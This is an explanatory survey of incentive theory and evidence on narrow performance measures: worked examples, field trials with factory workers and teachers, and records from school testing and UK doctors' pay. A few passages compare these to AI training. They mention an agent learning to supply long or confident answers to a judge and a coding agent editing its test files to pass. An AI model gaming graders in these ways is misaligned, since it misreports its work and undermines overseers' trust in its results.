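The cosine rule assumes that duties do not affect each other's costs, an assumption that fails under effort substitution. *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (Budde, 2006) shows how to correct the rule. The relevant angle is between the efforts the score produces and the efforts the principal would ideally want, both of which depend on the agent's costs.

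The correction can be large. In the earlier example with two competing duties, each worth 1, the surplus was 2.00 under flat pay and 2.17 under the best reward for one duty, and it would be 2.67 with full payment for both. Rewarding one duty thus achieves 0.17 of a possible gain of 0.67, or a quarter, whereas the simple cosine rule would give a half. If the duties were complements of the same strength, the true share would be three quarters. The rule therefore overstates the value of a narrow grader when duties compete and understates it when they help each other.

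Budde also gives a case in which a principal should choose the less congruent measure. The agent has two complementary duties, meaning that work on each makes the other easier, but only the first has value. One measure responds to the first duty alone, and the other responds equally to both. The second measure has more random error in absolute terms, but it draws more effort because the duties are complementary. If the agent is sufficiently risk-averse, the second measure requires less compensation for risk relative to the effort obtained, and this outweighs its poorer alignment.

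### Noise and subjective judgement

With independent duties, random error multiplies the share by a second factor, 1/(1 + rσ²/(g·g)), where r is the agent's dislike of risk and σ² is the variance of the error. In the three-duty example, the overall score captures everything if it is exact. If rσ² is 3, it captures half, which is less than an exact score that covers only two duties. The broader score is better only when rσ² is below 1.5. A principal choosing between a few reliable tests and a broad but erratic judgement faces this trade-off even if nobody can game the judgement.

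A supervisor's opinion is often the broadest measure available. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, analyse firms that combine such opinions with objective scores to reduce distortion. Bonuses based on opinion are hard to enforce, because a court can count the parts a worker made but cannot tell whether a supervisor honestly thought the work was careful. The firm can therefore promise a bonus for careful work and then deny that it was careful. Workers will believe the promise only if breaking it would cost the firm more in the future than it saves today.

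Suppose the bonus due is 10, the interest rate is 10% a year, and the arrangement earns the firm 2 a year more than objective measures alone would. Breaking the promise saves 10 but gives up a stream of income worth 20, so the firm pays. If a better test makes objective measures alone more attractive and cuts the advantage to 0.5 a year, the stream is worth only 5 and the firm will break its promise. Baker and colleagues find that if objective measures are close enough to perfect, no subjective arrangement of this kind can survive. Better objective measures can also have the opposite effect, by making the ongoing relationship more valuable and giving the firm more reason to protect it.

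When only the principal can see the value of the work, getting the principal to report it honestly is costly. Gibbons and Kaplan suggest that the parties may then prefer to keep the formal measures and use judgement only to set their weights. For example, a sales manager might give the quarter's sales less weight if both the manager and the salesperson know that the region's largest customer has shut down.

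Some errors in a supervisor's judgement do more harm than others. A lenient supervisor who gives everyone ten extra points leaves incentives unchanged, and the firm can adjust the salary to compensate. Inconsistent marking adds noise. Favouritism weakens the link between work and score, because favourites do well whatever they do and others have less to gain by trying. If agents can win favour through flattery or lobbying, those activities become a kind of padding, which Milgrom and John Roberts modelled in 1988 as "influence activities". A judge's preference for long or confident answers has the same effect once the agent learns to supply them. Whether these faults outweigh the distortions of an exam is an empirical question, and a randomised trial in Pakistani schools has compared the two kinds of reward.

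### Hiding which duties count

A principal who cannot measure everything can check a few duties and keep the agent from knowing which. Exams with unseen questions work this way. Jeremy Bentham recommended the method for civil service tests in 1830, arguing that candidates would have to prepare the whole subject. Bevan and Hood proposed more randomness in 2004 as a remedy for gaming in England's National Health Service, which had been scoring its organisations on published lists of indicators.

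The three-duty example shows the simplest benefit. If the grader always checks the same duty, the principal gets a third of the surplus. Suppose instead the grader picks one duty at random after the work is done and pays 3 per point. Each duty then has an expected reward of 1 per unit, just as under the full overall score, so an agent who doesn't mind risk gives full effort to all three. The principal gets the whole surplus with a third of the checking that the full score requires.

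This result depends on the duties having independent costs. Ederer and colleagues study a harder case, in which the agent can freely swap effort between two duties and finds one slightly easier. If both duties earn the same known rate, the agent does only the easier one. Paying more for the harder duty would restore the balance, but only the agent knows which duty that is. Offering a choice of contracts does not help either, because agents are attracted to the contract that pays extra for the duty they already find easy. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of linear contracts with known rates can persuade both types of agent to work on both duties.

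In the opaque scheme, the principal commits to a coin toss between two pay formulas, each favouring a different duty. Neglecting one duty makes the agent's pay depend more on the toss, so a risk-averse agent can reduce the risk by dividing work more evenly. Suppose the harder duty takes 10% more effort per unit and only the duty that wins the toss earns a reward, at a rate of 1. Under the model's formulas, an agent with a risk aversion of 1 gives 0.28 units to the easier duty and 0.18 to the harder. With a risk aversion of 4, the split is 0.24 and 0.22. With a risk aversion of 0.2 or less, the agent ignores the harder duty completely, as it would without the coin toss.

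Three conditions are necessary for opacity to beat a known contract:

- The agent knows something about its own costs that the principal does not. Otherwise the principal can simply pay more for the harder duty.
- The agent dislikes risk enough to work on both duties.
- The principal wants a balance of duties strongly enough to outweigh the agent's preference for one of them.

If any of these three conditions fails, the principal can use some known contract to get the same total effort with less risk, and so avoid the extra pay that a risk-averse agent would demand. Even when all three hold, opacity may not be worth that extra pay. It works best when the agent only slightly prefers one duty, strongly dislikes risk, and faces measurement errors that are small or closely correlated across duties. The comparison covers only simple linear formulas. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that a more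 complicated known contract could in principle outperform the coin toss, but argue that it would be hard to describe and hard for agents to understand.

The principal does not have to toss the coin in advance. In an earlier version of the paper, Ederer and colleagues let the principal see the results first and then choose which formula to apply. The principal will tend to pick the cheaper formula, which pays a low rate for whatever the agent did most of. This gives the agent a further reason to balance its efforts, and the principal does at least as well as with the coin.

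Hiding which duties count is different from hiding the test questions. A coding agent that expects only tests to count has no reason to write documentation, even if the tests are hidden. The threat of a check works only for duties that someone can measure. Standard reinforcement learning raises a model's average score, roughly as an agent indifferent to risk would. Training with randomly dropped rubric criteria could therefore still cover the duties with less grading, as in the three-duty example, but it could not rely on risk aversion to make the model balance its effort among them.

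## Randomised trials with factory workers and teachers

The models leave open how much people do without a reward and whether their duties compete, but field trials can help answer both questions. In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random who gets a reward, so the people with and without it should otherwise be alike on average. Four such trials, one in Chinese factories and three in schools in Kenya, India and Pakistan, also measured work that did not count towards the reward.

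### Speed and defects in Chinese factories

Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, studied 126 workers at five firms in Fujian province. Each worked independently on a simple job, such as packing wall clocks or labelling alarm devices. The firms already counted every worker's output, but they inspected at most 5% of the products and did not record who had made them, so workers could take less care with almost no risk of being caught.

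The researchers hired inspectors to check every unit, either in a separate room or while the workers were off duty, and to trace each defect to a worker and an hour. The workers did not know about the inspections or the experiment.

A session typically lasted three days. On the first day, the researchers recorded normal output. On the second, a random half of the workers could earn a bonus for output above an hourly target, while the other half received only a letter thanking them for their hard work. The two groups swapped on the third day. In one session, workers had been fitting an average of 597 clock components an hour, and the bonus paid 0.2 yuan for each one above 700. Bonuses came to about 40% of base pay.

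Compared with the letter, the bonus raised output by about 16%, and defects rose too. The results differed sharply between the three firms that paid a flat hourly wage and the two that already paid piece rates. The defect rate below is the share of all possible errors that workers made.

| Base pay | Increase in output due to the bonus | Defect rate with the letter | Defect rate with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
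| Flat hourly wage | 29% | 2.37% | 3.16% |
| Piece rate | 4% | 0.123% | 0.125% |

Among flat-wage workers, the average defect rate rose by a third. Hong and colleagues' main estimate is much larger, at 97%, but it is hard to interpret because it uses logarithms. A quarter of the hourly records contained no defects, so the researchers had to add a tiny number to every record before taking logarithms, which makes a change from no defects to one or two count as an enormous increase. They found the same pattern with the plain defect rate, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

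Hong and colleagues explain the difference between the two groups with a version of the Holmström-Milgrom model. Piece-rate workers are already rewarded for speed, so they are working faster than flat-wage workers when the bonus arrives. If the marginal cost of working faster rises at an increasing rate, the same bonus produces less extra output from piece-rate workers and so takes less effort away from quality. The explanation needs this assumption because when marginal cost rises at a constant rate, as in the earlier worked example, an increase of 0.5 in the reward rate has the same effect at any starting point. The assumption is plausible for manual work, where people eventually reach a physical limit.

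This explanation doesn't imply that piece rates protect quality. In the model, piece-rate workers had already reduced quality before the experiment began, and a trial that adds a bonus to existing pay cannot detect that earlier loss.

The comparison between flat-wage and piece-rate workers is also weaker evidence than the comparison between bonus and letter, because the firms chose the base pay themselves. The jobs also differed, as three of the four piece-rate sessions involved fitting clock components at a single firm. Defects in the piece-rate sessions were rare even before the bonus, and the estimate for these workers is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable loss of quality. In their working paper, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2013) wrote that the bonus raised piece-rate workers' output slightly "without affecting quality". In the journal article, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) wrote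 more cautiously that the trade-off was statistically significant only for flat-wage workers, so chance could account for the change among piece-rate workers.

Flat-wage workers produced about 21% more on the day of the letter than on the first day, although the letter promised them nothing. The main estimate shows no rise in their defects, though the raw average rose somewhat. In an earlier experiment at one of the same factories, Hossain and List paid a bonus for quantity on jobs where managers could see the quality, and found no loss of quality. Observing a duty may therefore protect it even if no pay depends on it.

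Output minus defects still rose under the bonus, so a firm could come out ahead despite the neglect if defects are cheap to fix. If a faulty alarm costs far more than a good one earns, the firm would do better without the bonus.

### Exam prizes in Kenya

In 1998 a Dutch charity, International Child Support, began offering prizes to teachers in 50 primary schools in western Kenya. The schools were chosen at random from 100 that the government considered in need of help. Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) report the results in *Teacher Incentives*. The prizes, such as suits, tea sets and bed linen, were worth between 21% and 43% of a typical teacher's monthly salary. They went to all teachers of grades 4 to 8 in the schools with the highest or most improved average scores on the district's exams.

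The designers anticipated that schools might keep weak pupils away from the exams, so in most subjects they counted an absent pupil as scoring 15 out of 100, less than the 25 a pupil could expect from guessing. They also counted pupils who had dropped out since the start of the programme as absent, which gave teachers a reason to keep pupils from dropping out.

In the second year, scores on the prize formula were 0.22 standard deviations higher in the prize schools than in the comparison schools. For scale, a gain of 0.1 standard deviations moves a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 54th. But about two-thirds of the increase came from getting more enrolled pupils to sit the exams. The dropout rate did not change.

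Pupils who sat the district exams also scored about 0.14 standard deviations higher. To find out whether they had learned more, the charity gave pupils in all 100 schools separate exams with no prizes attached. The estimated effect on these scores was close to zero in the second year.

Exam technique may explain why the effects differed between the district and charity exams. The district exams were almost entirely multiple-choice, while most questions on the second-year charity exams required written answers. Teachers in preparation sessions told pupils never to leave a multiple-choice question blank. The harder part of the charity's English exam included four multiple-choice questions, and the prize schools had a larger advantage on these than on the written-answer questions. But four questions are not many, and the difference in effects between the two sets of exams could be due to chance.

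The teachers' behaviour fits the same account. Headteachers in the prize schools were 7 percentage points more likely to report preparation sessions, held in the evenings, at weekends and during holidays. Unannounced visits showed no improvement in teachers' attendance, in a region where they were absent about a fifth of the time. Three-quarters of the teachers interviewed said they had assigned more homework because of the prizes, but their pupils' reports showed no increase.

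The prizes ended after two years, and in the following year the effect on scores under the prize formula disappeared. The advantage on the district exams fell to about 0.08 standard deviations. So many pupils had left the sample by then that Glewwe and colleagues could not tell whether the original gains had lasted or faded completely.

The trial provides good evidence of teaching to the test, but it does not show effort substitution. Attendance, homework and scores on the charity's unrewarded exams did not improve, but they did not clearly get worse either. This is possibly because preparation sessions outside school hours did not compete with ordinary lessons, or because many of the teachers were already putting little effort into their unrewarded duties, so the prizes had little to displace. A modest effect on the unrewarded exams in either direction also remains possible, since the 95%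 confidence interval runs from roughly −0.14 to 0.11 standard deviations.

### Wider gains in India

In the Indian trial, teacher bonuses led to gains in both rewarded and unrewarded subjects. Muralidharan and Sundararaman's *Teacher Performance Pay* (2011) compares 200 government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh that offered bonuses with 100 that did not. Half of the bonus schools paid each teacher according to the improvement of their own pupils, while the other half paid all teachers the same bonus, based on the whole school's improvement.

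Only mathematics and language scores counted towards the bonus. In the first year, the bonus was 500 rupees for each percentage point by which average scores improved beyond the first five. An improvement of 10 points therefore earned 2,500 rupees, compared with a regular monthly salary of about 8,000. The average bonus was around 3% of annual pay.

The researchers designed the score to be hard to game. Few questions appeared twice, and external teams gave the tests and checked the pupils' identities. The tests were marked centrally at the end of each day. Pupils who missed the final test lowered the teacher's average. Because the bonus rose steadily with the average gain, teachers had no reason to concentrate on pupils just below a pass mark.

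After two years, pupils in the bonus schools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.17 higher in language. They also did significantly better in science and social studies, which carried no bonus for teachers. About 30% of the questions on the rewarded tests were "conceptual", meaning that they tested familiar knowledge in a different form from the textbook exercises. Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2009) reported gains on both these and the routine questions.

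The gains continued to grow in schools with individual bonuses. *Long-Term Effects of Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan, 2011) reports that pupils who spent all five years of primary school under that scheme finished 0.54 standard deviations ahead in mathematics and 0.35 ahead in language.

These results contradict the simple prediction that rewarding two subjects will harm the others. They are compatible with the theory if the duties were complements, which is plausible because one teacher usually taught every subject to a grade. Habits that made mathematics lessons more productive might also have made science lessons easier to teach.

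But the same scores could arise without complementary duties in the theory's sense, which concerns the teacher's cost of effort. A pupil who reads better can learn more from a science textbook even if the teacher puts no extra effort into science.

Muralidharan and Sundararaman emphasise two other features of Indian schools. The first is low effort. In a national survey, a quarter of teachers were absent on a given day and fewer than half were teaching. When teachers do so little, a reward can increase their total effort enough to outweigh a worse division of it between tasks. The bonuses did not improve attendance, but teachers who were present taught more and taught more effectively. The second is that the school system is built around exams, so good teaching and exam preparation may already be much alike. Frequent testing can also help pupils remember material that the tests leave out.

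Glewwe and colleagues suggest that test-taking technique pupils learned for one subject may have helped them in another, because between a fifth and two-fifths of the questions on the rewarded tests were multiple-choice. This could make the gains in learning look larger than they were, but it would not explain gains on questions that pupils had to answer in writing.

It is also unclear why India's results were better than Kenya's. The Indian trial included both individual and group bonuses, and after two years the individual scheme had raised scores by 0.28 standard deviations, compared with 0.15 for the group scheme. The Kenyan teachers always shared their prizes, which they knew were temporary. The two trials also used different tests, and any of these differences could have affected the results.

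### Tests or managers in Pakistan

The Kenyan and Indian trials compared a narrow reward with no reward. Andrabi and Brown (2022), in *Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Teacher Productivity*, added a broader one, which makes theirs the most direct test of that remedy. They worked with a private school system in Pakistan and randomly assigned 234 schools to one of three contracts for a year:

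- Every teacher received a 5% raise.
- Teachers received raises of 0 to 10% according to their pupils' progress on tests.
- Teachers received raises of 0 to 10% according to their manager's evaluation.

For the test-based raise, the researchers compared each pupil with others in the school system who had started at the same level. For the evaluation, managers, usually principals or vice-principals, could use any criteria but had to tell teachers what they were. The criteria included spoken English, classroom discipline and help with after-school events, so the evaluation was close to a holistic judgement.

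Both performance contracts ranked teachers within their school and paid them on the same scale. For instance, the top tenth received 10% and the next 30% received 7%. The contracts therefore differed only in what determined the ranking.

Andrabi and Brown tested pupils after the contract year and surveyed them about their attitudes, including whether they enjoyed their classes and felt sympathy for others. They also recorded about 6,800 hours of lessons. The table gives the estimated effect of each performance contract compared with the flat raise. The last column gives the probability of a gap between the two contracts at least as large as the one observed if they had the same effect.

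| Outcome | Test-based raise | Manager-set raise | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores (standard deviations) | +0.09 | +0.09 | 0.89 |
| Socio-emotional outcomes, average (standard deviations) | −0.03 | +0.02 | 0.09 |
| Love of learning (standard deviations) | −0.09 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Wish to change school (standard deviations) | +0.09 | −0.03 | below 0.01 |
| Test preparation (minutes in a 20-minute observation) | +0.58 | +0.11 | 0.02 |
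| Teacher's days at work in the year | +2.4 | +5.9 | 0.30 |

The two contracts raised test scores equally. Andrabi and Brown included questions from international exams and the previous year's syllabus, which teachers had no reason to rehearse, and pupils improved on these too. So the test-based contract produced learning, not just memorised answers.

The evidence that this contract harmed other outcomes is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Its average effect on socio-emotional outcomes, compared with a flat raise, was small and could easily have arisen by chance. The clearest differences were between the two performance contracts, in whether pupils enjoyed learning and liked their school. The researchers found no difference in ethical attitudes, civic attitudes or inquisitiveness. The comparison with the flat raise is the relevant one for effort substitution, and it gives only a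 hint of neglect. The trial provides better evidence that the manager's evaluation was the better of the two rewards.

In the recorded lessons, teachers on the test-based contract spent about five times as long on test preparation as those on a flat raise, though still under a minute in each 20-minute observation. Their lessons involved pupils less, and the atmosphere was somewhat worse, with more shouting and stricter discipline. Teachers on the manager-set contract showed neither of these changes. According to J-PAL's *The Effects of Performance Pay among Private School Teachers in Pakistan*, the changes in behaviour occurred mainly among teachers who had not wanted performance pay when first asked.

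### Separating noise from distortion

A manager's evaluation could work better than a test because it rewards a better mix of duties or because it responds more reliably to effort. Andrabi and Brown call a poor mix "distortion", which is the opposite of congruity, and an unreliable response "noise". In the Holmström-Milgrom model, noise matters because workers dislike risk. In a ranking with fixed prizes, noise also makes a teacher's rank depend more on luck and less on effort, which weakens the incentive even for a teacher who doesn't mind risk.

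Andrabi and Brown first asked teachers how much control they had over their raises and whether hard work was rewarded. Teachers considered the managers' evaluations about 0.14 standard deviations less noisy than the tests. Many evidently felt that test results depended on things they could not influence.

The researchers next used differences between managers to estimate how noise in teachers' raises affects test scores. Teachers judged how accurately their own manager would rate three colleagues. An inaccurate manager makes raises noisier only in schools where the manager sets them. The researchers therefore compared the effect of inaccurate managers in those schools with their effect in the other schools, where they might still do other kinds of harm. They estimated that an increase of one standard deviation in noise lowers test scores by 0.17 standard deviations.

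They studied distortion in a similar way. Managers set goals for each teacher before anyone knew which school would get which contract, and the goals could affect pay only in schools where the manager's evaluation did. In those schools, more emphasis on test results raised test scores but worsened socio-emotional outcomes. More emphasis on professional development, such as training and work with colleagues, also raised test scores, with no detectable loss elsewhere.

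Combined, these estimates suggest why the two contracts had equal effects on test scores. Compared with the other contract, the manager-set contract's lower noise raised scores by about 0.14 × 0.17 = 0.02 standard deviations and its weaker focus on tests lowered them by about 0.03, so the two effects nearly cancel. For socio-emotional outcomes, lower noise and lower distortion each favoured the manager-set contract by about 0.01. Together they explain less than half of the 0.04 gap used in the calculation.

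This breakdown is less reliable than the comparison of the contracts, because nobody randomly assigned accurate managers or particular goals to schools. The estimated effect of noise is also imprecise (its standard error is half the estimate), so the almost perfect fit for test scores is partly luck.

### How far managers' judgement can be trusted

The success of the manager-set raise depended on which manager was judging. Andrabi and Brown found that it had no effect on test scores under the fifth of managers whom teachers considered least accurate. Managers in this school system were unusually well informed, because they observed each teacher nearly five times a year, about twice the average in American schools. They also cared about learning. When they rated descriptions of imaginary teachers, they gave progress on tests twice as much weight as either classroom discipline or attendance.

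The researchers looked for favouritism and found little. Teachers on the manager-set contract were no more likely than those on the test-based contract to say that it favoured certain people, and managers gave imaginary teachers the same ratings whether the names were male or female. Surveys might miss subtler favours, though, and teachers had only a year to learn what flatters their manager.

*Hierarchy and Performance Pay* describes a related experiment with government advisers to farmers in 131 subdistricts (tehsils) of Punjab, Pakistan. All the bonus schemes increased outreach. Bonuses based on digital activity records mainly led advisers to revisit the same farmers, which earned them credit but may have been worth less than reaching new people. Bonuses awarded by supervisors, who were themselves lightly overseen, led to more training sessions for farmers.

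### When neglect appears

A reward causes neglect of an unmeasured duty only if people perform that duty worse than they would have without the reward, not if they merely fail to improve. This clearly happened only among the flat-wage workers in China. The test-based raise in Pakistan may have had a milder effect of the same kind. In Kenya, performance on the unrewarded duties stayed about the same, and in India, results in the unrewarded subjects improved. Neglect is therefore common enough to take seriously, but a narrow reward does not always cause it.

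The starting reward helps explain the pattern within the Chinese factories, and competition between duties helps explain the differences among the trials. A worker who packs clocks faster has less time to check each one, and a lesson spent on practice questions leaves less time for discussion. Kenyan teachers could add preparation sessions in the evening without shortening a lesson, and Indian teachers had idle time during the school day. But no trial randomly varied the starting reward or how much duties competed. Both explanations came partly from looking at the results, and other differences between the settings could account for those results.

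The findings also depend on what the researchers measured. The Indian trial's favourable results are for academic subjects and types of question, while the clearest difference in Pakistan was in whether children liked their school. Better science scores in India do not rule out a similar effect on how Indian children felt about school.

The trials also indicate what a principal would lose by removing a reward. In the Chinese flat-wage factories, a return to ordinary pay would have cut the defect rate from about 3.2% to 2.4%, but output would have been much lower. In Pakistan, a flat raise avoided any harm from test-based pay but lost its gain in learning. Basing pay on the manager's evaluation kept that gain without the apparent harm, so in those schools a broader measure worked better than a weaker reward.

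## Records from school testing and doctors' pay

The field trials lasted between a few days and five years and involved at most a few hundred schools. Governments have also tied rewards and penalties to measured performance, and their records cover millions of pupils and patients. These records can also show what happens when a reward ends. But governments rarely choose at random who is eligible for a reward, so researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it, usually from earlier trends or from a similar place with a different policy.

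### Two exams in Chicago

In the mid-1990s Chicago's public schools began using reading and mathematics scores on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice exam, to decide whether pupils in grades 3, 6 and 8 could move up a grade. In autumn 1997 about 20% of third-graders had to repeat the year. Schools where fewer than 15% of pupils reached the national norm in reading went on probation, and their staff could lose their jobs.

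The economist Brian Jacob summarised his study of the results in *High Stakes in Chicago*, published in Education Next. By 2000, pupils scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.2 higher in reading than expected from their backgrounds and the earlier trend. The gain in mathematics was about a quarter of the usual difference between consecutive grades. Scores in other midwestern cities, which had no such policy, stayed roughly flat.

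Chicago's pupils also took a state exam that carried no penalties. Their scores on it were already catching up with those of other Illinois cities before the policy began. Once the Iowa test had consequences, the gap on the state exam narrowed no faster than before in grades 3 and 6, but somewhat faster in grade 8, mainly in reading.

An exam can only sample a subject, and its scores are inflated when pupils improve on the sample without a matching improvement in the subject as a whole. Daniel Koretz of Harvard has studied score inflation at length. The standard way to detect it is to compare the results with those of a second exam, often called an audit test, that covers the same subject but gives teachers no reason to prepare for it. If scores rise three times as much on the exam that counts as on the audit test, two-thirds of the gain has not carried over. Kentucky and Texas, for example,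 made much larger gains on their own tests than on the national assessment.

Jacob was reluctant to draw that conclusion about Chicago because the two exams were not equivalent. The Iowa test emphasised computation, while the state exam gave more weight to problem-solving. Pupils may also have tried harder on the exam that decided their promotion and less hard on the one that no longer seemed to matter. Either difference could produce a gap between the two sets of scores even if pupils had learned more.

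The share of questions answered correctly rose by 7.1 percentage points on number concepts and 6.8 on computation, but by only 4.3 on problem-solving. Pupils also left fewer questions blank, although Jacob found that guessing could explain only a small part of the gains. Teachers seem to have concentrated on the skills that the exam weighted most heavily and that were perhaps easiest to teach. Yet pupils improved in every area, and their scores on the state exam kept rising too, so this is evidence of uneven progress rather than decline.

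In the full study, published in 2005, Jacob reported a similar pattern across subjects. Scores in science and social studies, which carried no penalties, rose less than scores in reading and mathematics. Effort substitution predicts this, but it would also happen if teachers worked harder on the rewarded subjects and taught the others as before. Schools also placed more pupils in special education, which kept many weak scores out of the official results, but this accounts for only a small fraction of the overall gain.

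Koretz has written that higher scores are "of no interest" unless they show greater mastery of the whole subject. Jacob objects that a child who learns to add fractions has gained something even if the improvement doesn't extend to the rest of the subject. Both positions are reasonable, but Jacob is asking whether the measured duty improved, while Koretz is asking whether the score can stand in for the rest of the mandate.

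### Cheating and absence

An audit test can show that a gain failed to carry over, but not why. Teachers might have dropped problem-solving to drill computation, taught pupils exam technique, or changed their answers. *Rotten Apples*, by Jacob and Levitt (2003), looks for changed answers in Chicago. Their method flags classrooms where scores fluctuate unexpectedly and pupils' answers form suspicious patterns, such as the same block of answers on many sheets.

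By one estimate, serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4–5% of elementary classrooms each year, and the rate of cheating responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives. NBER's *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?* describes a follow-up in which the city retested classrooms under close supervision. Scores fell sharply in the classrooms that the method had flagged, while other classrooms with large gains kept those gains.

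Cheating on this scale cannot explain the rise in Chicago's scores. If 5% of classrooms cheated, their scores would have had to rise by 6 standard deviations to raise the city's average by 0.3. The true rate may be higher, since the method detects only serious cases, but it would have to be many times higher to explain much of the rise.

Altering answer sheets is cheating, like a coding agent editing its test files, and is a different problem from effort substitution. Supervised retests would expose the altered sheets, but they would not restore science lessons that a teacher had replaced with arithmetic.

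Schools can also distort their average score by changing who sits the exam, as the Kenyan prize schools did when they got more pupils to attend. Bennett, Neilson and Rojas Souyet (2026) find in *Beyond Exclusion* that testing in Chile changes test-day attendance by between −8 and +4 percentage points, depending on pupils' grades. Only younger, low-performing pupils were more likely to stay away. A school's average may therefore rise without better teaching or cheating.

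### Later lives in Texas

Deming and Jennings (2012), presenting early work on Texas, pointed out that neither higher scores nor evidence of gaming shows whether pupils end up better off. *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings*, the finished study by Deming, Cohodes and colleagues, follows pupils from the state's public high schools in the 1990s into adulthood. Pupils at schools that risked the lowest rating, "Low Performing", did better on the state exams. They were also more likely to go to college and complete a four-year degree, and they earned more at 25.

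This is the strongest evidence from schools against a purely pessimistic view of narrow rewards. Earnings at 25 depend on everything a school taught, tested or not, and no teacher can drill a pupil for them. If the threatened schools neglected unmeasured duties, that neglect harmed these outcomes less than whatever else the schools did helped them. The study cannot rule out neglect, since civic attitudes or a love of reading might have suffered without affecting earnings.

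The results were worse in schools under pressure to reach a higher rating. Their pupils gained nothing on average, and the lowest scorers later had much less education and lower earnings. These schools tended to classify more weak pupils as needing special education, which exempted them from the exams that counted. A school at risk of the bottom rating had to teach its weakest pupils to avoid it, whereas a school aiming for a better rating could raise its scores partly by excluding them from the exams. Both groups faced the same exam, so the difference came from how the rating rules attached consequences to scores.

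National evidence is also fairly favourable. Researchers at Columbia Business School and elsewhere studied No Child Left Behind, the 2001 law that extended test-based accountability across the United States. Each state set its own standard, so a school almost certain to fail in one state might have passed easily in another, and the researchers could compare similar schools under different pressure. Pressure had neutral or positive effects on low-stakes exams in reading, mathematics and science, and on pupils' enjoyment of learning. It also led teachers without tenure to work longer hours in the grades whose test scores counted. As in the Indian trial, more total effort could explain why science did not suffer. The finding on enjoyment contrasts with Pakistan, where test-based pay seemed to make school less pleasant.

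Raising the stakes of a test does not always make its scores less informative. Reyes, Riehl and Xu found that scores on a Brazilian national exam predicted students' college performance better after selective universities began using it for admissions, although the gap between richer and poorer candidates widened. However, the reward went to the candidates, not to teachers with other duties to neglect.

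### Paying family doctors for indicators

In 2004 the UK introduced the Quality and Outcomes Framework, which tied up to a quarter of family doctors' income to about 150 quality indicators. A practice earned points according to the share of eligible patients who received a given test or treatment, such as a blood pressure check for people with diabetes. Payment usually began when 40% of eligible patients had received it and stopped rising at an upper threshold. By 2007 a full score was worth about £31,000 per doctor. Practices could exclude patients they considered unsuitable.

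The scheme used many indicators partly to prevent neglect by measuring more of the job. *Incentive payments are not related to expected health gain* compares the payments for 28 indicators with estimates of the lives and years of healthy life that each treatment could save, and finds no relationship. The scheme covered many duties, but the weights it gave them were not congruent with the value of the care.

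Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2011) conducted the main study of activities the scheme did not pay for, *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*. They used the records of 653,500 patients at 148 English practices to follow 23 paid activities and 19 unpaid ones. For each activity, they projected the trend from the three years between 2000 and 2003 forward and compared it with what doctors did under the scheme. The table gives the difference in percentage points.

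| Type of activity | First year of payments | Third year of payments |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement, paid | +14.5 | +3.9 |
| Measurement, unpaid | +0.3 | −5.6 |
| Prescribing, paid | +4.3 | +2.9 |
| Prescribing, unpaid | −0.9 | −1.7 |

Doran and colleagues conclude that the improvements in paid care probably led to small losses elsewhere. But those losses are relative to a projection, and unpaid care kept improving throughout. For example, practices were not paid to test the blood sugar of patients with high blood pressure. The share of these patients with a recorded test rose from 25% to 46% in the three years before the scheme was announced. If that trend had continued, it would have reached 91% by the third year of payments, but the actual figure was 78%. The scheme may well have slowed practices' progress, but few trends this steep continue for long.

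Six of the 23 paid activities also finished significantly below their projections. Payment is unlikely to have made doctors neglect the activities it rewarded, so some of the projections were probably too high. Doran and colleagues checked their method by predicting the last year before the scheme from the two years before it. They found only small errors, but a method that is accurate one year ahead may not be accurate four years ahead.

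The timing is also hard to explain by effort substitution. Paid care jumped in the first year, while unpaid care followed its expected trend. Unpaid care fell below that trend only after the gains in paid care levelled off. One possible explanation is that much of the early jump required little effort. The four largest increases, all above 30 points, were in recording whether patients smoked, and practices may already have been asking some patients without writing down the answer.

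Critics offered other explanations for the results. In their reply, *A sad fact widely known*, Doran, Reeves and colleagues (2011) argued that it would be an extraordinary coincidence if doctors had begun to give paid activities a higher priority for unrelated reasons just as the payments began. This argument is persuasive for the paid activities, where the break is sudden, but weaker for the gradual slowdown in unpaid care. Because the scheme began everywhere at once, there is no comparison group of practices without it that could settle the question.

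Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme*, reviewed 30 studies of the scheme. Across the paid indicators, the median gain over the earlier trend was 6.1 percentage points after one year and 0.7 after three. Unpaid indicators were 1.9 points below trend after three years, but all 19 of them come from the study by Doran and colleagues, so this result adds no independent evidence of neglect. The review also reports that patients found it slightly harder to see the same doctor, and that many staff believed they were giving less attention to unpaid care and to patients' own concerns. Other studies in the review found the opposite spillover, with practices recording risk factors more often even for patient groups that brought them no payment.

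### Withdrawing the payments

The UK later removed many of these payments, providing a rare test of weaker rewards. *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives* (Minchin, Roland and colleagues, 2018) compared 12 indicators that lost their payments in 2014 with six that kept them, at 2,819 English practices. Performance fell immediately on all 12 and hardly changed on the other six. Records of lifestyle advice to people with high blood pressure fell by 62 percentage points, while thyroid tests for people with an underactive thyroid fell by 12 points.

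The difference between those two figures suggests that much of the decline was in record-keeping, because a practice can give advice without recording it, while a laboratory test enters the record automatically. A larger change in Scotland shows the same pattern. The Scottish government abolished the whole scheme in 2016 to reduce bureaucracy and give doctors more time for patients, while England kept it. *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (Morales, Minchin and colleagues, 2023) compared the two countries on 16 indicators, including the following.

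| Indicator | How it enters the record | Scotland relative to England after three years (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Care plan for serious mental illness | Tick box | −40.2 |
| Foot screening in diabetes | Tick box | −22.8 |
| Controlled blood pressure in people with hypertension | Typed in by staff, as a coded value or a note | −13.7 |
| Blood sugar below the highest threshold in diabetes | Laboratory result, automatic | −5.0 |
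| Drugs to prevent clots in heart disease | Mostly electronic prescription | −1.4 (could be chance) |

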